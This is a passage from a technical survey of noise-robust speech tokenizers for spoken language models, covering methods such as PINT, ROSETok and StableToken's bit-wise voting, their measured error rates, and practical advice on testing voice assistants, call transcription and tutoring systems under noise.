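A computer-altered copy of a recording differs from the original only in ways the researcher chose. Recordings of two people saying the same words differ in many more ways, so later work has trained on such pairs. Singh, Arora and Demuynck (2025), in *BEST-STD 2.0*, paired recordings of the same term by different speakers, added noise or echo to one, aligned the frames, and trained the tokenizer to assign matching frames to the same codebook entries. As in Spin, a balancing step spreads the frames evenly over the codebook.

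Singh and colleagues measured the share of distinct tokens that two people's recordings of the same term had in common. With their new tokenizer, the share was 0.86 on clean speech and 0.72 in noise at −5 dB, which was noisier than any of the training speech. With their previous tokenizer, it fell from 0.72 to 0.21. They only tested search, so it is unknown whether such tokens would help a language model.

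Wagner, Thallinger and colleagues (2026), in *Content is What Remains*, apply the idea to general speech tokens with PINT, a tokenizer that starts from HuBERT. They argue that if enough people say the same sentence in different voices, accents, moods and rooms, the recordings share only the words. They collected English recordings in which many speakers read the same sentences, and added synthetic voices and altered copies for audiobooks and lectures with only one reader.

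Training has two stages. In stage A, the encoder learns from three losses:

L_A = 0.5 L_alignment + 2 L_word + 10 L_phoneme

The alignment loss finds the best way to line up two recordings of the same sentence spoken at different speeds, then penalises the remaining distance between their vectors. The word loss averages the vectors over each word, pulls together the averages for the same word, and pushes apart the averages for words that sound different. The phoneme loss requires a small decoder to transcribe the speech sounds from the vectors, which it could not do if the encoder had collapsed.

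Vectors that lie close together can still be assigned different tokens, so stage B trains the token sequence itself. A slowly updated copy of the model tokenizes one recording of each sentence and merges repeated tokens. The model then has to produce that sequence for every other recording of the sentence, using CTC to allow for differences in speed. The encoder, codebook and sequence all adapt together, which Gat and colleagues had avoided because it damaged the distinctions between sounds. PINT's other losses seem to prevent that damage, since its error rate in separating similar sounds across speakers is 4.2%, compared with 6.6% for HuBERT.

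Wagner and colleagues trained small recognisers on clean audiobooks, either on continuous features or on tokens from a vocabulary of 200.

| Encoder | WER, continuous | WER, tokens | Cost of quantising, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 11.0% | 21.4% | 10.4 |
| WavLM | 11.5% | 18.4% | 6.9 |
| PINT | 9.8% | 12.1% | 2.3 |
| PINT trained with a CTC loss alone | 10.8% | 12.0% | 1.2 |

Quantising degrades PINT far less than it degrades HuBERT, but the comparison favours PINT. It uses 200 clusters, which is few for k-means, since Wang et al. still saw large gains beyond 1,000. PINT also learned from transcripts, unlike HuBERT.

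The CTC-only version in the last row, trained without the alignment and word losses, had just as low a WER on tokens, so aligning speakers can't be what kept the WER low. Alignment did make the tokens more consistent between speakers. When two people said the same sentence, 6.6% of PINT's tokens differed, compared with 22.8% of HuBERT's and 31.8% of the CTC-only version's.

Wagner and colleagues trained PINT to treat recordings of noise as speech with an empty transcript. They then tested it on two kinds of noise that were not in its training data, with nobody speaking. PINT produced the same single token throughout, while HuBERT used 139 different tokens and WavLM 191. A language model could learn to treat that token as silence, which might stop it from inventing words in pauses. PINT's training also included speech with added noise, echo and channel distortion, but the test contained no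 speech, so it does not show whether a sentence spoken over the same noise gets the same tokens as it does in quiet. A test like Song and colleagues' would show this.

### Noisy input, clean target

A codec can learn to ignore noise more directly if it is trained to reconstruct clean speech from a noisy recording. Zhang, Mi and colleagues trained their tokenizer, ROSETok-Base, this way on about 96,700 hours of Chinese and English speech, adding Gaussian noise to the input and using the clean original as the target. The tokenizer has the structure of the DAC codec, with an encoder, nine stacked codebooks and a decoder.

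Learning to reconstruct sound doesn't by itself teach a codec about words, so ROSETok's training also uses Whisper's encoder as a teacher. Whisper's encoder processes the clean recording, and ROSETok's encoder learns to match that output from the noisy version. The penalty for mismatches again applies to the vectors before quantisation.

Zhang, Mi and colleagues trained smaller versions on audiobooks alone to find out what each part contributes. They then measured how well a simple classifier could recognise spoken commands from the encoder's features.

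| Version | Clean commands | Noisy commands |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.1 | 60.0 |
| Without noisy training input | 69.3 | 11.4 |
| Without the Whisper teacher | 7.1 | 5.2 |

Small ROSETok versions trained without noisy input scored far lower on noisy commands but 8 points higher on clean ones. Noise training did not hurt performance on clean speech in R-Spin or PINT. PINT's WER on clean speech was 12.1% with noise training and 12.5% without. Those two methods started from encoders that already represented speech well, while the small ROSETok versions apparently had to learn everything from a limited collection, which noise made harder. The full-size ROSETok, paired with a small language model, scored 93.0 on clean commands and 92.9 on noisy ones. Nobody trained a full-size version without noise, so it is unknown whether more data would eliminate the loss on clean commands.

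The version without a teacher rebuilt noisy speech as intelligibly as the full method, by an automatic measure, but its features were nearly useless for commands. The choice of teacher mattered almost as much as having one. Replacing Whisper with HuBERT in the larger model lowered the command score from 73.9 to 31.5, though the quality of the rebuilt sound did not change.

All the command scores come from features taken before quantisation, and the tests used Gaussian noise, as in training. The scores show that ROSETok's encoder resists that kind of noise. They do not show how many of its nine tokens per frame change in noise, or how well it works in a café or an echoing room.

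### What the tokens lose

A tokenizer that learns to ignore a difference loses information about it. Wagner and colleagues measured this loss by training classifiers on PINT's features. Accuracy at recognising the speaker fell from 93.1% with HuBERT to 1.2% with PINT. Accuracy at recognising which of eight emotions an actor was expressing fell from 55.4% to 32.1%. Emotion recognition suffered because the training data includes the same sentences spoken in different emotions, and PINT was trained to give the same tokens to an angry reading and a sad one.

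A tokenizer can learn to resist noise without losing information about emotion. When Wagner and colleagues left the noise out of PINT's training, emotion accuracy was even lower, at 27.5%. When they kept only the training objective for transcribing speech sounds, it was 44.2%. Most of the damage therefore came from aligning different readings of a sentence, and some came from concentrating on speech sounds. A developer who wants a voice assistant to notice distress could train on noise and echo and leave out pairs of readings that differ in emotion.

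Pitch is a harder case because it distinguishes words in languages such as Mandarin, where ordinary k-means tokens already lose some of it. Gat and colleagues, Messica and Adi, and the Spin methods all alter the pitch of the voice and train the tokenizer to ignore the change. This training may do no harm in Mandarin, since moving a whole recording up or down keeps the rise and fall within each syllable, but these studies trained and tested their tokenizers almost entirely on English and did not check the effect on Mandarin.

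The tokens also lose information about background sound. PINT assigned the same token to every noise in its test, so a language model that receives only those tokens can't distinguish rain from a crowded restaurant.

Some designs separately store the information that their tokens discard. With 100 tokens, the speaker could be identified from NAST's single vector per recording 98.2% of the time, while NAST's tokens held less information about the speaker than k-means tokens did. An average over a whole recording can capture a voice, but not a rise in pitch on the last word that turns a statement into a question. Wagner and colleagues propose using PINT's tokens to represent words in a codec whose other codebooks represent the voice. Those other codebooks would have to encode every detail of the sound, and in existing codecs the tokens from such codebooks change most in noise.

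## Can a tokenizer correct its own errors by voting?

Voting can correct some of a tokenizer's errors. With most of the methods above, once noise pushes a vector across a boundary, the token is wrong and later stages of the tokenizer can't repair it. Song and colleagues' StableToken quantises each frame five times and combines the results by majority vote. This vote helps, but most of StableToken's resistance to noise comes from how the five quantisers are trained together.

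### Thirteen bits for each token

StableToken starts from Whisper's large recogniser and, like the GLM-4-Voice tokenizer, has its quantiser in the middle of the encoder. It first averages neighbouring frames, which leaves 25 vectors a second. Five small linear layers, called branches, then each turn the averaged vector h into 13 numbers:

p_i = W_i h + b_i, for branches i = 1 to 5

The tokenizer uses only the signs of these numbers. Each positive number becomes a 1 and each negative number becomes a 0. The resulting 13 bits, read as a binary number, are the token's index, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible tokens. *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists this method as lookup-free quantisation, because the tokenizer does not have to search a codebook for the nearest entry.

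A bit flips when its number crosses zero. If noise shifts h by d, the number changes by w·d, where w is the row of W_i that produces it. For example, a bit whose number is 0.3 flips with a change of −0.4 but not with a change of −0.2. A branch has 13 bits, and flipping any one of them gives a different token. The language model looks up a separate vector for each token, so it has no built-in information about which tokens differ by a single bit.

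StableToken then takes a majority vote on each bit separately. The branches have different weights, so their boundaries for the same bit lie in different places, and noise changes the result only if it pushes h across at least three of the five boundaries.

Running five complete tokenizers would take much more computation, and a simple vote could not combine their outputs, because separately trained tokenizers use the same numbers for different sounds. StableToken runs the encoder once and repeats only the last step. Each branch adds about 17,000 parameters to a model of 320 million. StableToken processes 30 seconds of speech in 63 milliseconds on a graphics processor, the same time as the GLM-4-Voice tokenizer.

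### How the vote recovers token 3485

Song and colleagues give an example of voting on a noisy recording. At one position, the clean version produces token 3485, but three of the five branches output the wrong token for the noisy version.

| | Token | Last eight bits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | 3485 | 10011101 |
| Branch 1, noisy | 3485 | 10011101 |
| Branch 2, noisy | 3517 | 10111101 |
| Branch 3, noisy | 3517 | 10111101 |
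| Branch 4, noisy | 3485 | 10011101 |
| Branch 5, noisy | 3357 | 00011101 |
| Result of the vote | 3485 | 10011101 |

Branches 2 and 3 have the third of these bits wrong. That bit is worth 32, so they give 3517. Branch 5 has the first bit wrong, which is worth 128, so it gives 3357. The third bit is 0 in three branches and 1 in two, so the vote gives 0. The first bit is 1 in four branches and 0 in one, so the vote gives 1. The branches agree on all the other bits, and the result is 3485.

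A vote on whole tokens would have failed here because 3485 and 3517 have two votes each. Voting on bits works as long as the branches make different mistakes. If noise had flipped the same bit in three branches, the vote would have chosen the wrong token. The paper gives four examples of successful correction but doesn't report how often the vote fails.

### How much five independent voters could gain

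Suppose noise flips each bit with probability 0.05, independently of every other bit and branch. A single branch gets the whole token right only if all 13 bits survive:

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

With five branches, a bit comes out wrong only if at least three branches have it wrong:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The chance that all 13 voted bits are right is then (1 − 0.0012)¹³, or about 98.5%. Choosing the most common whole token instead would be right roughly 80% of the time under the same assumptions.

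However, the branches are not independent, because all five receive the same vector h from the same encoder. If noise has moved h a long way, it has probably moved it across several boundaries for the same bit. If half of the errors come from a shift that flips a bit in all five branches and the other half remain independent, the chance of a correct token falls from 98.5% to about 72%. If every error were shared, voting would not correct any of them.

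Measurements suggest that the branches of StableToken share nearly all their errors. In everyday noise at 16 dB, a single-branch version had a unit edit distance (UED) of 23.7%. If that is roughly the share of tokens with at least one wrong bit, each bit flipped about 2% of the time. If five branches made errors independently at that rate, voting would leave only about one token in a thousand wrong. The five-branch version, trained without any noise, had a UED of 21.0%.

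Adding more voters also helps little because their errors are not independent. In shorter training runs, UED in everyday noise was 14.9% with three voters, 14.1% with five and 13.8% with seven. If the errors were independent, they would have fallen more than tenfold from three voters to five.

### Training with a noisy minority

During training, the program makes a degraded copy of each recording and passes both versions through the encoder. Two of the five branches, chosen at random each time, receive the vector from the noisy copy, and the other three receive the clean one. The consensus loss then penalises the distance between each branch's 13 numbers and the average over all five:

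L_consensus = ⅕ Σ |p_i − p̄|², where p̄ = ⅕ Σ p_i

Suppose the three clean branches give 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 for one of the numbers, and the two noisy ones give −0.2 and −0.1. The average is 0.18, which is positive because the clean branches outnumber the noisy ones. Training pulls the noisy branches towards 0.18, across the boundary to the correct side. It also pulls the clean branches down a little, but they stay positive.

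The penalty applies to the numbers before quantisation rather than to their signs, as in most of the methods in the last section. The share of noisy branches also matters. In the shorter runs, UED in Gaussian noise was 20.9% with one noisy branch out of five and 18.7% with two.

Three other terms complete the training objective:

L = L_transcription + 0.25 L_consensus + 0.25 L_commitment + L_codebook

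The transcription loss comes from the rest of the Whisper recogniser, which transcribes the quantised speech. The commitment loss keeps the vectors close to their quantised versions, and the codebook loss encourages even use of the 8,192 tokens. The transcription and codebook losses help prevent every frame from getting the same token. English audiobooks used 8,139 of the tokens, with an entropy of 12.43 bits out of a possible 13, equivalent to about 5,500 equally common tokens. StableToken's stability therefore does not come from using few tokens.

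In training, the later layers receive the average of the five branches' signs instead of the vote. This average can be −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 or 1, so it records how close the vote was. In use, the tokenizer rounds it to a single bit, so the language model receives the same bit for a 3–2 vote as for a 5–0 one. Onda and colleagues removed about half of the noise-related disadvantage of k-means tokens by keeping similar information about certainty, so StableToken's vote margins might be worth passing to the language model, but nobody has tried it.

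### Where the stability comes from

Song and colleagues built the full system up from a single branch and measured each version. The first three columns of numbers are UEDs. The last is the word error rate (WER) on the harder LibriSpeech set, without added noise, for the recogniser trained with the tokenizer.

| Version | Gaussian noise | Everyday sounds | Bit crushing | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
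| One branch | 34.5% | 23.7% | 19.8% | 5.9% |
| Five branches with voting | 30.8% | 21.0% | 17.3% | 5.5% |
| Noisy minority added | 24.8% | 17.0% | 14.0% | 4.9% |
| Consensus loss added | 12.9% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 4.7% |

UED in everyday noise fell 13 points from the first row to the last. Voting accounts for 2.7 of those points, training on noisy speech for 4.0, and the consensus loss for 6.3, so about four fifths of the improvement comes from training. Training's share is about the same for Gaussian noise and bit crushing.

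The experiment does not show whether the training needs the voting, because Song and colleagues did not test a single branch with noisy training and a penalty on the distance between its clean and noisy vectors. Several of the methods in the last section do something close to this. The consensus loss also partly works against the vote, because it pushes the branches towards the same 13 numbers, and the more alike they become, the more errors they share. Running the finished tokenizer with only one of its five branches would show how much the vote still contributes. This would be easy to do with the trained weights and the script for measuring edit distance that Song and colleagues released in February 2026.

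StableToken's UED averaged 10.2% over the six disturbances, compared with 16.5% for the next best tokenizer, R-Spin, which has a quarter as many tokens.

The test conditions suited it, though. Its training noise included Gaussian, pink and brown noise, bit crushing and recorded sounds, in ranges that covered every level in the test. The other tokenizers had mostly trained without such noise. The researchers held back ten categories of recorded sound from training, and UED was nearly the same on these (11.0%) as on the categories used in training (10.7%). But the training noise also came from two other large collections of everyday sounds, which probably included similar sounds. Neither the training nor the edit-distance test included echo, telephone bandwidth or lossy compression.

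The tokens are about equally stable throughout a clip. StableToken processes speech in pieces of up to 30 seconds, and a frame near the end of a piece has less sound after it for the encoder to use. In Gaussian noise, UED was 13.9% in the first 15% of each clip, 12.6% in the middle and 13.7% in the last 15%. The test used whole clips, so it doesn't cover live use, where a tokenizer may have to output a token after a fraction of a second.

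### Steadier tokens in a language model

To see whether stable tokens help a language model, Song and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen2.5-3B on StableToken's tokens, using the same settings as for the GLM-4-Voice, CosyVoice and CosyVoice2 copies. For transcription, they trained the copies on LibriSpeech and a multilingual audiobook collection. They then added the held-out everyday sounds to LibriSpeech test recordings for transcription, and to acted emotional speech in English and Chinese for the emotion task. The table compares StableToken with the best of the other three tokenizers at each noise level.

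| SNR | WER, StableToken | WER, best other | Emotion accuracy, StableToken | Emotion accuracy, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise added | 8.5% | 8.8% | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| 15 dB | 9.7% | 10.3% | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| 10 dB | 11.4% | 13.4% | 80.7% | 65.7% |
| 5 dB | 14.2% | 20.2% | 74.8% | 58.9% |
| 0 dB | 20.3% | 29.9% | 67.4% | 53.5% |

On transcription, StableToken's lead is negligible without noise and grows to almost 10 points at 0 dB. From clean speech to 0 dB, the WER rose 2.4-fold with StableToken and 3.4-fold with the best other tokenizer. The 0 dB condition is also much noisier than 12 dB, the noisiest level used for recorded sounds in StableToken's training.

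The other two systems had WERs of 12.3% and 13.9% on clean speech, although Song and colleagues describe all four systems as comparable there. Noise therefore doesn't cause all of their deficit on noisy speech.

The language model also does not seem to use the tokens well. The recogniser trained alongside StableToken got 2.0% of words wrong on the easier LibriSpeech set and 4.7% on the harder one, while Qwen2.5-3B got 8.5% wrong without added noise. The quantised speech evidently contained more information about the words than Qwen had learned to use. Some of the errors in noise may therefore come from the language model's limited training on speech, in which case more training could reduce them.

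Emotion accuracy, by contrast, is the same across the tokenizers on clean speech, so a tokenizer trained to ignore noise can keep as much of the speaker's emotion as ordinary tokenizers do. But even mild noise at 15 dB creates a 10-point gap, which stays between 10 and 16 points down to 0 dB. These scores can't be compared with the much lower ones that Wang and colleagues obtained with k-means tokens, because the language models here had trained on recordings from the same acted collection.

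The quantiser's position in the encoder affects how well emotion is preserved. In the shorter training runs, placing it after layer 24 instead of layer 16 lowered UED in Gaussian noise from 18.7% to 13.7%, but also lowered emotion accuracy from 67.4% to 59.5%. Deeper layers have already dropped much of the detail that noise disturbs, including much of the pitch and rhythm that express emotion. Placing the quantiser after layer 8 gave worse results than layer 16 on both measures, with a UED of 22.1% and an accuracy of 66.9%.

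On CHiME-4, the copy with StableToken had a WER of 35.9% on the real recordings and 30.6% on the simulated ones. GLM-4-Voice, the best of the others, had 51.1% and 43.1%. The reduction of about 30% is large, but a system that gets about a third of the words wrong is still of little practical use.

These figures can't be compared with the much lower ones that Wang and colleagues reported for HuBERT tokens, because Wang and colleagues trained most of their models on CHiME-4 speech and Song and colleagues trained none of theirs on it. Wang and colleagues' LibriSpeech-only model also did better, but the two experiments differed in other ways too. Only the ranking of the four tokenizers within the StableToken experiment is reliable.

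That experiment also compares tokenizers only with one another, not with Whisper's continuous features, so it doesn't measure how much of the remaining error comes from quantisation. The one direct measurement is the intent-recognition test by Zhang, Mi and colleagues, in which quantising StableToken's representation lowered its score by nearly 6 points, with or without noise. If the same holds for transcription, voting and consensus training have removed most of the extra harm that noise does to tokens, but not the loss from quantisation itself.

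### Variation that the vote doesn't cover

Differences in speaker and prosody, as well as noise, can make the same words give different tokens. Wagner and colleagues point out that StableToken does nothing about these differences, which led them to train their own tokenizer on many readings of the same sentence. Two people saying the same thing in a quiet room probably still produce quite different StableToken sequences, though nobody has measured how different.

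Ignoring background sound also has a price when the sound is what the user asks about. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniAudio-Token*, a later tokenizer from much of the same team, tested Qwen2.5-3B with five tokenizers on multiple-choice questions about audio:

| Tokenizer | Speech | Everyday sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 45.1% | 58.6% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 43.2% | 60.1% | 62.3% |
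| CosyVoice2 | 39.9% | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| WavTokenizer | 36.9% | 60.4% | 57.8% |
| UniAudio-Token | 45.1% | 70.3% | 68.0% |

StableToken tied for first on speech but came last on sounds and music. It trailed GLM-4-Voice and CosyVoice2 by only 1.5 to 3 points on sounds, which could be chance, but by more than 6 on music. These lower scores are a plausible result of training a tokenizer to give the same output with or without background sound.

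UniAudio-Token has no voting. It uses a single quantiser with the same vocabulary size of 8,192 and the same rate of 25 tokens a second, and it learns to describe the speaker and the surroundings as well as to transcribe. A small network, the gate, controls how much detail from an early encoder layer is added to the deep features before quantisation. When the researchers mixed music into speech, the gate let through more of this detail as the music got louder, so the tokens probably change with the background by design. Dropping the vote did no visible harm on clean speech, where a recogniser got 3.5% of words wrong in speech rebuilt from UniAudio-Token's tokens and 3.8% with StableToken's. The paper reports no edit distances or transcription tests in noise, so it is unknown how much of StableToken's stability the new design loses.

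## What should someone deploying a spoken language model do about noise?

For most products, continuous features from an encoder trained with noise are the safer input, because they give better results than tokens from the same encoder in most tests, quiet or noisy. Tokens take up far less space and make training faster. Whether that makes up for the lost accuracy depends on where the speech has to be sent, how much of it the developer must store, and what the product does when it gets the speech wrong.

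### What each form costs

Wang and colleagues count 819,200 bits for a second of continuous features (25 vectors of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each) and 650 bits for a second of tokens (50 tokens at 13 bits each). Neither count quite matches the system they built. The system joins two frames into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which doubles the first figure. Its tokens are 13-bit units from a 6,000-unit vocabulary, but a second of speech needs only 15 to 30 of them, or 195 to 390 bits.

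Comparing both forms with ordinary audio is more useful for a deployment. The last column applies the rates to 13 million hours, the amount of audio that Moonshot AI collected to pre-train its open model Kimi-Audio (*Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, 2025).

| Form | Bits per second | One hour | 13 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous features | 819,200 | 369 MB | 4.8 PB |
| Uncompressed audio (16,000 samples of 16 bits) | 256,000 | 115 MB | 1.5 PB |
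| Landline phone audio (8,000 samples of 8 bits) | 64,000 | 29 MB | 0.4 PB |
| Tokens | 650 | 0.3 MB | 3.8 TB |

Continuous features take three times as much space as the recording they come from, so there is little reason to send them over a network. A product can send the audio and compute the features on a server. Kimi-Audio's app, for example, streams sound to a server that computes both tokens and features. Tokens save bandwidth only if the user's device runs the tokenizer, which can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the saving matters only when the connection is too slow for compressed audio.

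Wang and colleagues also recommend tokens for models that run entirely on a phone or other device. The gain there is smaller than one would expect from the bit counts. The device has to run the speech encoder either way, and the language model turns every token back into a full-width vector before it computes anything. Its workload depends on the number of positions per second, which was similar for tokens and continuous features.

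Storage matters more to developers training a model than to those deploying it. A developer can encode millions of hours of speech once and store the output as tokens, but storing that much speech as features is hardly practical. Without stored features, the developer has to keep the audio and run the encoder again on every training pass. Stored features also go out of date if the encoder is still being trained, and Moonshot began training Kimi-Audio's Whisper encoder about a fifth of the way through pre-training.

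In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on tokens took 21% to 27% as long as training on continuous features. That saving could be reason enough to choose tokens for a team that trains many models, such as one per language. A team that adapts a single model once would save the time only once, and all its users would be exposed to the extra errors.

A model that speaks needs tokens for its output, because it has to choose the next piece of sound the same way it chooses the next word. Tokens also let it learn from speech without transcripts, by predicting what comes next. But Kimi-Audio predicts tokens and also takes in continuous features, so a model that speaks doesn't have to use only tokens as input.

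### Feeding the model both

A quantiser discards the difference between a vector and its codebook entry, while a hybrid input keeps some of it. For example, if features at 0.53 and 0.98 both become the token for 1, the remainders are −0.47 and −0.02. If the model also receives these remainders, its input shows that the first feature nearly became a different token.

Ploujnikov, Verdini and colleagues (2026), in *HybridCodec*, build an input of this kind. They tokenize features from the lower layers of WavLM, subtract the quantised version from the original, and compress the remainder into a short continuous vector. They then trained a small language model to transcribe audiobooks from the tokens alone or from both. These are the word error rates (WERs):

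| Frames per second | Tokens only | Tokens and remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.1% | 23.4% |
| 25 | 31.5% | 28.4% |
| 12.5 | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| 6.25 | 29.1% | 27.4% |

The remainders helped at every rate, but the test used only clean recordings, and error rates above 20% on clean audiobooks are far too high for a product. The experiment also had no version with continuous features alone, so it can't show whether the tokens contributed anything.

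Kimi-Audio uses both discrete tokens and continuous features. It looks up a vector for each GLM-4-Voice token, reduces the Whisper features to the same 12.5 frames a second, and adds the two. If noise changes a token, its vector is wrong while the Whisper features have only shifted, and the model has to learn in training how far to rely on each. Moonshot reports a WER of 1.28% on the easier LibriSpeech test set, but its tests don't cover a range of noise levels or include a version of the model with either input removed.

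*VCB Bench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational models, covers Kimi-Audio and has a section on noise. But it tests finished models that differ in more than their input, so it can't isolate the effect of adding continuous features to tokens. The closest test of this in noise is by Onda and colleagues, whose weighted tokens closed about half of the gap to continuous features on CHiME-4. A developer who already has a token system could try that weighting first, since it needs no retraining.

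### A voice assistant in a car

The microphone in a car picks up fairly steady noise from the engine, tyres and wind, as well as changing sounds from the radio and passengers. Drivers also raise their voices at speed. The main risk is that the assistant takes a wrong action. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, give the example of an assistant that mishears "fifteen Oak Street" as "fifty Oak Street" and sends a package to the wrong house. They point out that a bystander can cause the same mistake by saying "fifty" while the user is talking, even if the assistant hears every word correctly.

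For the steady noise, the CHiME-4 comparisons are the most relevant, since some of the recordings were made on a bus. On the real recordings, Ashihara and colleagues got about twice as many errors with tokens as with continuous features from an unmodified WavLM, but the gap nearly closed once they trained the encoder on noisy speech and added a second language model. A car maker would therefore probably gain more from training the encoder on vehicle noise than from choosing between tokens and features. *CAVEMOVE* (2025), a database of sound recorded inside moving vehicles, is one source of test material.

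Background voices are a harder problem than other noise. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) tested commercial voice agents on simulated customer calls. The agents completed 38.7% of calls with no background sound, 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Street noise did no measurable harm, with 41.4% of calls completed. Some of the test set-ups had noise reduction switched off, which may have made the results worse.

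Neither discrete tokens nor continuous features obviously help with background speech from a television, because an encoder built to represent speech represents that speech too. The assistant has to work out who is speaking and whether they are speaking to it. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5 correctly ignored coughs, murmurs of agreement and remarks to other people only 6% of the time. Agents from Google and xAI did so 54% and 57% of the time.

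Product design can limit the damage from misheard speech whether the model uses discrete tokens or continuous features. A car assistant can change the cabin temperature without asking, since the driver can easily change it back, but it should repeat an address or a payment before acting. The car doesn't need a separate speech recogniser for this. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *MAC-SLU* that models taking in audio directly did about as well as a recogniser followed by a language model on car commands that contain several requests at once.

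### Transcribing telephone calls

Phone audio loses its upper frequencies and is compressed before it reaches a model. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two standard codecs, G.711 for landlines and internet calls and GSM for older mobile networks. It tested seven speech recognisers on this audio and on audio damaged in other ways. The table gives average error rates, measured in words for English and in characters for Korean.

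| Condition | English, read aloud | English, conversation | Korean, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| G.711 | 10.4% | 20.5% | 24.8% |
| GSM | 5.2% | 22.9% | 47.6% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% | 46.6% |
| Short bursts of noise between phrases | 6.7% | 87.6% | 140.5% |

The phone codecs worsened results on English conversation by at most 3 points, but GSM more than doubled the errors on Korean. A company that tests its call transcription only in English could therefore miss a serious fault in other languages.

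The last row shows the most worrying failure. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long, between stretches of speech. This added at most two seconds of noise and left every spoken word intact. An average error rate of 140% means that some recognisers wrote a lot of text that nobody had spoken. Phone calls often have similar gaps in speech, while one person looks something up or waits on hold.

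Names and numbers are the other weak point. In *τ-Voice*, which puts all its audio through G.711, agents often failed to identify customers because they misheard names and email addresses, even when the customer spelled them out. Background noise, muffling and lost audio together lowered task completion from 55% to 51% on average, and a range of accents lowered it by 10 points. The accented voices were synthetic, so the 10-point drop is only a rough guide.

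The case for continuous features on phone calls rests on results for other kinds of damage, because none of the same-encoder comparisons used phone audio. Even so, the company has little reason to accept the risk of tokens. The call already arrives as audio at 64,000 bits a second or less, so converting it to tokens would not reduce the data received. Tokens can't replace archived audio either, because the company may want to listen to a call again or transcribe it with a better model later.

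### A tutor that must hear emotion

A spoken tutor on a family laptop has to cope with room echo, a television or sibling in the background, and clipping when a child shouts into the microphone. It could transcribe "I'm fine" correctly and miss that the child is close to tears. It could also mistake an argument in the next room for the child's own anger.

The evidence for continuous features is strongest for emotion, pitch and rhythm. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, models recognised emotion far more accurately from continuous features than from tokens. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) reports that k-means tokens preserve pitch and rhythm well only when there are so many clusters that the tokens are close to continuous features.

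Noise widens the differences between tokenizers. Song and colleagues trained language models that did about equally well on clean emotional speech, but in noise the one using StableToken's tokens led by 10 points or more. The size of the gap between tokens and continuous features on noisy emotional speech is unknown, because Song and colleagues didn't test continuous features and Wang and colleagues didn't include noisy emotional speech in their comparison.

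A tokenizer with noise training is a risky choice for a tutor if its training also taught it to give the same tokens to an angry and a calm reading of a sentence. Other tokenizers are designed to keep the sound as well as the words. MiMo-Audio's developers, for example, trained its tokenizer both to rebuild the audio and to produce text (*VocalGrad*, 2026). Another candidate is Kimi-Audio's combined input. Kimi-Audio scored 59.1 on MELD, a collection of emotional dialogue, against 49.8 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes continuous features. But Moonshot had fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on MELD data, so its lead may not be due to the input.

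The tutor's developer should also test with children. Tay and colleagues note that children speak at a higher pitch and with less regular rhythm than the adults whose speech developers use to train most models. A system trained to recognize emotion from adult actors may misinterpret children's pitch and rhythm.

### Testing before launch

A useful test starts with recordings of real users making real requests where they will use the product. A second microphone close to the speaker's mouth records a nearly clean copy of each request, including the raised voices and hesitations that actors reading in a studio leave out.

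The tester can then make graded versions of the clean copies, adding each kind of damage in the order it occurs in real use. The tester first adds echo, using a room impulse response measured on site, and then adds noise from the same place at signal-to-noise ratios of 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and −5 dB, excluding pauses when calculating speech power. Clipping and the phone or network codec come last because they act on speech and noise together. Some versions should have only one kind of damage, so that the tester can tell which kind causes the failures.

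A developer who has not yet chosen between discrete tokens and continuous features can run both through this series of tests, using the same encoder. Building the token version takes little compute because k-means needs only a sample of the encoder's vectors, but the language model needs separate training for each input. The training data should contain the same kinds of noise for both.

WER alone is a poor guide to the result. Hearing "fifty" for "fifteen" in "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" is one error in seven words, or 14%. Dropping "a" gives the same 14% and does no harm. Ivry and colleagues propose running the same agent on the original and the degraded recording of each request, and scoring four things in the conversations that follow:

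- whether the agent reached the user's goal
- whether it did anything forbidden on the way, such as placing a wrong order and cancelling it later
- whether the agent, after a question or a correction, used the user's answer to carry on with the task
- how much extra effort the user had to make, such as additional turns or repeated information

An agent that guesses the missing house number correctly reaches the goal but fails the test, because it acted without knowing the number. Ivry and colleagues have so far illustrated the method only with made-up results. The replies the agent gets to its questions are also free of noise, which makes the test too easy, since a driver who repeats an address is still in the same noisy car.

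Both the clean and the noisy scores belong in the results. The noisy score predicts what users will experience, and the difference between the two shows how much of the failure is due to noise. In Ray and colleagues' *τ-Voice*, the voice agents completed only 31% to 51% of tasks without added noise, against 85% for a text model, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

Small tests can't detect moderate drops in success rate. If an agent completes a share p of n attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With 60 attempts and a 40% success rate, the margin is 12 points. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 370 attempts. Averages can also hide the worst cases, so Tay and colleagues recommend plotting the 90th percentile of the error rate as the damage increases and looking for the point where the curve bends sharply upwards.

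### Counting invented words

The simplest way to test whether a model outputs words that nobody said is to give it recordings without speech, where any text is an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites an earlier study in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such clips, often stock phrases like those in video subtitles.

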